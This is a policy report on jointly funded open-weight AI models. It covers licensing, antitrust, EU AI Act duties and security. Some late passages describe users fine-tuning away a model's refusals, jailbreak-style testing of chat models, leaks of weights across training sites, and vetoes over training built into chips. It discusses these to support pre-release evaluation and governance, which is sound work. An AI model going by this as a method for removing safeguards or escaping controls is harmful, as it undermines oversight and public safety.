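In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Linux and other shared software, announced that Nvidia would use a new licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for future Nemotron models and three other model families. The foundation created OpenMDW (short for Open Model, Data, and Weights) with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*.

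The full text, which Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted to the Open Source Initiative for review, is only about a page long. Its main terms are:

1. The licence covers the model and any data, documentation and software that the developer supplies with it.
2. Users may do whatever they like with these materials for free, under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law.
3. Anyone who passes the materials on must include the licence and the original notices.
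4. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first.
5. The licence does not restrict what people do with the model's outputs.

| Licence | Example | Limits on use | Conditions for passing on copies | Effect of a lawsuit by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | None | Keep the licence and notices | A patent or copyright claim against the materials ends all rights |
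| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | None | Keep the licence and notice | None |
| Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | None | Keep the licence and notices; mark changed files | A patent claim ends the patent licence |
| Responsible AI License | BLOOM | A list of forbidden uses | Pass on the same restrictions | A patent claim ends the patent licence |
| Llama licence | Llama 3.1 | Meta's use policy; the largest companies need separate permission | Keep the licence and credit Llama | An intellectual property claim against Meta ends the licence |

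OpenMDW, MIT and Apache give users almost the same freedom. The Llama licence gives Meta more control, and Tan and colleagues criticise it as explicitly revocable. They also point out that OpenAI's terms of service forbid people to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenMDW allows this, so a company may use Nemotron to generate training data for a competing model. Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, lists distillation, hosting and commercial deployment among the permitted uses.

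The clause on lawsuits has caused the most dispute in the Open Source Initiative's review. Suppose a newspaper runs Nemotron on its own servers and comes to believe that Nvidia trained it on the newspaper's articles. If it sued, claiming that the model infringes its copyright, it would lose the right to use the model. Apache 2.0 has no such penalty for copyright claims. Dolan, a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, replied to critics that the Initiative had approved a comparable clause before. In an exchange with Dolan, Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat warned against adopting a looser standard just because the licence is for AI. The Initiative had not decided by late August.

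Nvidia is by far the largest user of OpenMDW. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, published on the licence's own website, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers, 30 of them from Nvidia. The licence applies only to what a developer chooses to publish, so a company could use it for weights alone and keep the rest secret. It also doesn't require users to share their improvements. One reader of Interconnects expected the members of any consortium to race to add private improvements to the shared model, and OpenMDW would allow this.

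The freedom to change a model is worth a great deal because changing one is cheap. Suppose a company further trains a model of the size of Marin's largest on a billion tokens of its own text. At the speed and price used earlier:

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 operations ≈ 96 GPU-hours ≈ $260

Updating all 535 billion parameters would take only about an hour, but it would need more than 100 H100s just to hold the model and the optimiser state. Methods that change fewer weights need fewer chips. A much deeper revision, training the model on a trillion tokens, would cost about $260,000. Pretraining a replacement would cost the $4.7 million calculated earlier, plus experiments and salaries.

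Users can therefore improve an open-weight model for some time after its developer stops. But they can't cheaply change its basic design, and much of the progress between generations comes from better designs. An open licence permits them to build a successor but doesn't provide the compute to train it.

### When funders change course

Meta is the best-known company to retreat from open models. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of the Llama family, as Meta turns towards closed models. People who had downloaded earlier versions could keep using them but could not make Meta train another. Meta was also among the first signatories of the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, so a company's public support for openness does not reliably predict what it will release.

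People can keep running a downloaded model after its developer restricts a hosted service. Alibaba ended free access to Qwen Code, its programming tool, in April 2026, but anyone with a copy of Qwen's weights could still run them. The high-profile departures from the Qwen team are weaker evidence of a retreat, since people leave for many reasons and a company can hire replacements.

Ai2's compute supply was more secure than its team, which lost its chief executive and a leader of its NSF-funded project to Microsoft. A compute supplier can prevent the next model by withdrawing, but it can't produce one without people who know how. Interconnects counts researchers who study the inner workings of AI among the heaviest users of Ai2's Olmo language models. If Ai2 stopped making new ones, these researchers would still have the existing models, but they would be studying increasingly old ones.

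Nvidia's coalition nearly faced such a test in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board unanimously reinstated him after input from the US government left it confident that he posed no national security risk. The coalition's members had no vote on who would lead the company that pays for their chips.

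### When users carried a model on

Users have sometimes continued a line of work without its original developer. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images with text, but not its training data. LAION, the non-profit that trains on public supercomputers, collected a public dataset and made its own versions, called openCLIP. According to Tan and colleagues, people have downloaded these more than 60 million times.

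OpenFold is a similar case in biology. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, without its training code. Outside researchers wrote their own and trained the model from scratch. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, so this took far less compute than training a large language model would.

Nvidia further trained several of Meta's Llama models and released them under the name Llama Nemotron, then built the third generation of Nemotron from scratch. Nvidia did not need Meta's help because it had its own chips and engineers.

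In all three cases, someone other than the original developer supplied the compute. The cases also show that outsiders can build a successor without the original developer's permission or cooperation if the method is public or they can work it out. A group that wants to continue a model is better off with published data and training code than with the most generous licence on the weights alone.

Most models never attract such a group. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 percent of downloads. The people around a model are mostly users who ask for help, documentation or wider access, rather than developers who extend it. These users readily move to newer models, so a funder's withdrawal matters less while other companies keep releasing models, and much more if several stop at about the same time.

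### What competition law allows

Companies can train a model together to avoid depending on one funder, but competitors that cooperate risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces this risk without removing it. The act extended a 1984 law on joint research to cover joint production.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has two main effects on joint ventures. First, courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason, and cannot treat the venture as automatically illegal. Second, partners can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. Someone who wins an antitrust case can normally recover three times their loss, but against a venture that gave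 notice, they recover only the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs. If a court found that a model consortium had caused $200 million of harm, notice would reduce the damages from $600 million to $200 million, before interest and legal costs.

The act protects joint experiments, shared research results and the licensing of what the venture produces. It doesn't protect partners that divide up markets or exchange price, cost and sales information the project doesn't need. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. So consortium members could agree on a budget for the shared model, but not promise each other to stop training their own. That rules out the fullest form of the coordinated research spending that economists such as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin studied.

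For joint production, the limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States. Foreign partners qualify only if their countries treat American companies equally in such ventures. A consortium that trained its model in Europe could lose this protection if a court considered the final training run to be production rather than research.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many research agreements from the ban on anti-competitive deals. If the partners compete, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25 percent when they sign. Three developers with shares of 9, 7 and 5 percent would qualify, but a fourth with 6 percent would raise their total from 21 to 27 percent and take the agreement outside the exemption. The agreement could still be legal, but the partners would have to justify it on its own merits. Companies that do not compete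 with one another initially face no limit on market share, so a group of banks and retailers could qualify more easily than a group of leading AI developers.

Market shares are hard to calculate for models that people can download for free. The regulation allows other reliable evidence when sales figures are missing, but downloads, use and research spending could each give a different market share.

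The exemption applies only if every partner has full access to the final results, including the know-how, for further research and commercial use, though research institutes may agree to use the results only for research. Partners must also remain free to do their own work in the same field once the joint project ends. Members of a European consortium would therefore have a right to the training recipe, which would help them build the next model, even if the public received only the weights. A consortium that offered a cheaper membership with access to only some of the results, as GAO suggested for Sematech, might not qualify for the exemption.

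The exemption lasts for the duration of the research and, if the partners also market the results together, for seven years after the first sale. Several generations of models could appear in that time.

### Companies, governments or a commons?

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that open weights spread control over AI, because organisations can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also expect more competition among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. The signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights, but consider it riskier to leave advanced AI to a few closed providers. They want the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Those measures would help outsiders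 build new models, which a licence alone doesn't do.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first 25 signatories of the letter sold access to a closed frontier model. Reports of a possible ban on Chinese models had appeared four days before the letter. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The August list of signatories also includes Amazon, Open Athena, Arcee and Interconnects, but not Anthropic.

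Scott's main objection in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) is that the letter would spread AI through society while a few companies kept the infrastructure. Nvidia dominates advanced AI chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, and all four signed the letter. Scott argues that even a fully open model would not give workers or the public a say over data centres, labour conditions or how institutions use AI. The people who label data and check outputs, many of them in poorer countries, would get no share in the model they helped to make. The AI Now Institute, a research group, likewise describes AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrating in large technology companies.

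The comparison of the five arrangements supports Scott on who decides about the next model, but the signatories have the better case on the present one. A hospital that runs Nemotron on its own servers can keep using it whatever Nvidia does, and a customer that can leave has more bargaining power. Scott partly agrees, since he thinks open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence from commercial services.

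Advocates of public AI want governments to pay for what a licence doesn't provide. Tan and colleagues also want publicly accountable institutions to maintain the models. In a footnote, they compare AI to a lighthouse funded by fees on shipowners. Nobody uses up the light, but whoever collects the fees can affect who benefits. Similarly, anyone can copy a model's weights, but the owner of the computers can still charge for running it. The Contrarian's *How to build AI for democracy* also favours government-built models, which governments could offer free or at cost, and cites Switzerland and Singapore.

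A government's priorities can also shift after an election, and the users of a public model may have no more say in the next one than Nemotron's users have. Jacobin (2026) argues from the left that state ownership does not by itself give working people power over AI, and notes that even Donald Trump has proposed that the United States take large stakes in AI companies. A related worry is that companies would capture public projects. Tan and colleagues respond by pointing to institutions such as CERN that they consider well protected. But CERN's members are governments, so it is a better example of how to share control between countries than of how to give users a vote.

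Another proposal would give control to the people who use and maintain a shared resource. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without a private owner or direct state control. She found that the successful ones tended to follow eight principles:

1. The group knows what it shares and who belongs.
2. Its rules suit local conditions and link what members take to what they contribute.
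3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource answer to its users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious violations.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the group's right to organise.
8. In large systems, smaller groups operate within bigger ones.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies these principles to data, compute, models, shared knowledge and energy. He sorts existing projects into ten types. BLOOM is his clearest case of a jointly built open model, a type he rates highly on membership, collective decisions and monitoring. EuroHPC does well on the eighth principle because national computing centres operate within a European body. NAIRR, the American pool of research computers, falls short on the third because administrators decide who gets computing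 time. Nearly all the types lack graduated penalties, since expelling a member is often the only penalty available.

Garrido-Merchán's central claim is that a project that shares only one kind of resource remains vulnerable to whoever owns the others. Following earlier critics, he writes that a developer that publishes weights but keeps the data and compute has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". The retreat from Llama fits this claim well. He also mentions a proposal for licences that would require companies that profit from shared work to give something back. These licences might bring in money or improvements for a successor, but could also drive users to models with fewer conditions.

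BLOOM is harder to fit into Garrido-Merchán's account. He considers projects like it durable because they combine shared compute, an open model and good documentation, yet BLOOM's volunteers did not go on to train a larger successor. They governed the project together, but the French state owned the supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán's ratings are his own judgement of published evidence, and he describes them as a map rather than a measurement. He does not test whether projects that follow more of Ostrom's principles last longer.

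Ostrom's fishers also faced a different problem, because a fish that one person catches is gone for everyone else, whereas a million people can copy the same weights. Computing time is more like fish, since an hour that one project uses is lost to the others, so her principles apply most directly to shared machines such as NAIRR's. NAIRR's users could vote on how to divide the hours, which would bring it closer to her third principle, though most would probably prefer many small allocations to one large run.

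## Who answers for safety when many parties have paid?

In the European Union, legal responsibility for a jointly funded model falls mainly on whoever releases it. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can competently do many different tasks. A provider develops such a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, for money or for free. A donor or investor does not become a provider just by paying for chips.

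### Which partner is the provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to joint projects. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then releases it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. Depending on the facts and contracts, it can instead be the consortium itself, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

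On this reading, Nvidia will probably be the provider of Nemotron 4, and Open Athena the provider of Marin's 535B model. The other coalition members and the Huang Foundation would have no provider duties for these models. Hugging Face doesn't become a provider by hosting someone else's weights. OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners would normally leave the duties to their coordinator.

Every provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A coordinator can meet these obligations only if its partners disclose what is in the data they contribute, so it needs them to agree to this in writing before training starts.

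It also needs an agreement about fines. The European Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small non-profit coordinator could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, more than three times the $4.7 million rental cost of the example run. The guidelines don't cover civil liability, so they don't settle who would compensate a person harmed by the model.

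Some university projects may fall outside the act. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it covers free releases only when they are part of a commercial activity. A consortium that invites businesses to use its model would find it hard to rely on the research exemption.

### When the stricter rules apply

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which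 may be before training begins.

Partners can't avoid the threshold by dividing a run among themselves, because all compute used to train the model counts, whoever supplied the chips. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, and compute used to train any weights the project inherits. Failed experiments and exploratory research don't count. A model with 55 billion active parameters, like Nemotron 3 Ultra, reaches 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion training tokens.

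A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence. Planned safeguards don't justify an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

Providers of open models below the threshold do not have to write the technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Meta's Llama licence would fail this test because it requires the largest companies to get separate permission.

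If a coordinator gives paying members in the EU the weights 11 months before the public, it has probably already placed the model on the market. The exemption would not yet apply because the model is not public, so the coordinator would need the full documentation from the first day of members' access.

### One run and three later modifications

An open model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than Marin's largest, would be well above the level for a general-purpose model but at only a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the original developer keeps training it, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up the operations. The developer could use another 7.5 × 10^24, worth about $14 million at the October 2026 price, before reaching the threshold.

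A different party that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the new training takes more than a third of the original compute:

(2.5 × 10^24) ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 × 10^23 operations ≈ $1.6 million

| Later training by another party | Approximate cost | Combined operations | Effect on that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^20 operations | $260 | 2.5 × 10^24 | No provider duties |
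| 1 × 10^24 operations | $1.9 million | 3.5 × 10^24 | Provider of the modified model |
| 8 × 10^24 operations | $15 million | 1.05 × 10^25 | Provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk |

In the middle case, the second party must document only its own changes and data, and an open release would exempt it from the technical documentation. In the last case it loses that exemption, because the inherited operations count towards the total. It must also notify the Commission and take on the risk duties, though it did only about three-quarters of the training. The original developer's duties for its own release stay the same.

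The threshold is much lower if the second party can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. That party then becomes a provider if it uses a third of 10^23 operations to adapt the model, which costs about $63,000. A project that publishes its training compute, as Marin does, therefore lets its users adapt the model more extensively without taking on a provider's duties.

Project Tapestry could involve both situations. A participant that sends changes back to the shared base helps develop the coordinator's model. If it also releases its own national version, the one-third test applies to the extra training.

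### Changes in 2026 and the American state laws

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the definition of a provider stayed the same. The main change for joint projects is that the Commission's AI Office now has sole authority to supervise most products that a model's developer, or a company in the same corporate group, builds on that model.

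Consortium members are usually separate companies. If a member bank built a customer assistant on the shared model, the Commission would supervise the model, while national authorities would normally supervise the assistant. If the assistant gave harmful advice, each authority might see only part of the cause.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, has a higher threshold, covering developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million the year before. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

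California's law has no special rule for joint projects, and it defines affiliates by control. If ten large companies funded a new non-profit that none of them controlled, it could train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest duties, because its members' revenue would probably not count. If Nvidia trained the same model itself, all the duties would apply. Legislators could close this gap by counting the revenue of major funders, though that might discourage donations to university projects.

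### Who tests the model and who can stop it

The organisation that releases a pooled model usually also decides whether it is safe enough. Under its 2025 framework for frontier AI risks, Nvidia grades a model by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Before release, Nvidia lets only essential staff access the weights of models with frontier capabilities. Coalition members can report a problem with Nemotron 4 but cannot delay its release, because Nvidia has reserved the decision on whether and when to release it.

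Outsiders can use Marin's published checkpoints and data recipe to investigate how the model acquired a dangerous ability. But the tests Open Athena has publicised mainly measure quality, such as whether the model reaches its forecast loss. Ai2 also checks whether its chat models refuse harmful requests and whether users can trick them into complying. The public award that pays for Ai2's computers requires open release, which could make it harder for Ai2 to withhold a model that did badly on these safety checks.

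The Swiss institutes behind Apertus have planned for some problems that emerge after release. They advise anyone running the model to check every six months for a filter, based on people's deletion requests, that removes personal data from the model's output. The filter could protect someone whose details were in the training data, but only if those running the model install it.

The same limitation weakens the Commission's power to order a recall. The Commission could make a developer remove an open model from its official page, but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Since 10 August 2026, it has had detailed rules for evaluating models with the help of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But if an evaluation finds a serious danger after an open model has been released, it is too late to contain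 it.

Further training is cheap enough for a determined user to remove a model's refusals, so tests before release need to cover what people could turn the model into. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measuring the result. A consortium could require such a test and give an outside evaluator the power to postpone release.

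### Protecting weights at several sites

Before release, each additional copy of the weights is another chance for a leak, and low-communication training usually puts a copy at every site. If each of 20 sites independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking it during a run, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent

An early leak does limited harm to a project that is about to publish its weights, unless testing would have changed that decision. It does much more harm to countries that want to keep a frontier model to themselves.

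Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. The highest levels, which protect against hostile states, would require intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and work in windowless secure rooms. Belfield expects these measures to slow research and make recruitment harder, and he accepts that an allied project would be less secure than a purely national one.

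In his design, American security agencies would protect the training cluster, and partners could use the model through a central service. If licensed bodies in member countries held copies of the model, inspectors would check that those bodies did not pass on the weights or train the model to do something dangerous, much as inspectors now check that power stations do not divert nuclear fuel.

Belfield also describes future chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Such chips would give each partner a veto over training, which no existing pooled project offers. The partners would still need a separate rule for release, because a finished model can run on other chips.

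### Fewer rivals or one more

Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer because a developer that is far ahead can spend longer on testing without being overtaken. Suppose three developers could finish equally capable models in January, March and July. The first can test for two months and still release before anyone else. If it merges with the second, the partners can test for six months. But if a new project could finish in February, the first developer would have only one month to test.

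The effect of a joint project therefore depends on whether its members give up their own training runs. Belfield proposes that the project, if it goes well, absorb the remaining private and national efforts. One way to encourage this would be to sell the project the best chips first and eventually, perhaps, to sell them to nobody else for a time. He also expects that it would be harder to hide a training run or misuse a model in a project with several governments, which might reassure rivals such as China.

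Abecassis and colleagues expect their proposed partnership to improve safety by example, without replacing American or Chinese developers. Researchers who dislike secretive corporate development might move to a more responsible project, and companies would have to improve their practices to keep them. A public partnership would also face less pressure for quick profits. But the partnership would aim to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, which would put pressure on the current leaders.

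Belfield himself criticizes this kind of plan, calling an allied project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative". It could compete with an American project, and withholding chips, energy and researchers would slow that project relative to China, shrinking the lead that his safety argument depends on.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which each team can sacrifice safety for speed and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Giving teams more information about one another's capabilities can also increase it. The second finding is a reason for caution about Belfield's plan to reassure rivals by sharing information, although he proposes sharing evidence about safety and the timing of runs, not details of the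 models' capabilities.

The other objection is that joint projects spread dangerous capabilities. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because users can remove the safeguards. Abecassis and colleagues regard wider access as a benefit. They expect member states' differing interests to make it harder for any one country to withhold the technology, but those differences could also make it harder to hold back a dangerous model.

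So far, the evidence on racing supports the critics. Thinking Machines, Mistral and Reflection kept releasing their own models after joining the Nemotron Coalition, so the coalition has added a project without ending theirs. Nvidia's own research teams did merge their projects, but they had one employer, and American law does not protect a similar agreement among competitors.

The danger of spreading capabilities is smaller for now, because someone looking for a dangerous open model would gain little from Nemotron 3 Ultra while Kimi K3.1 Pro is available. The danger would grow if a pooled project released the strongest open model, or published training methods that helped others build a stronger one.

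Tracking what members and rivals do after a joint project begins would provide better evidence. If members cancel training runs and everyone spends longer on testing, that would support Belfield's argument. If members keep their own programmes and outside developers bring their releases forward, the project has probably intensified the race. To measure spread, evaluators could remove the new model's safeguards and compare what people can do with it to what they could already do with the best open model.
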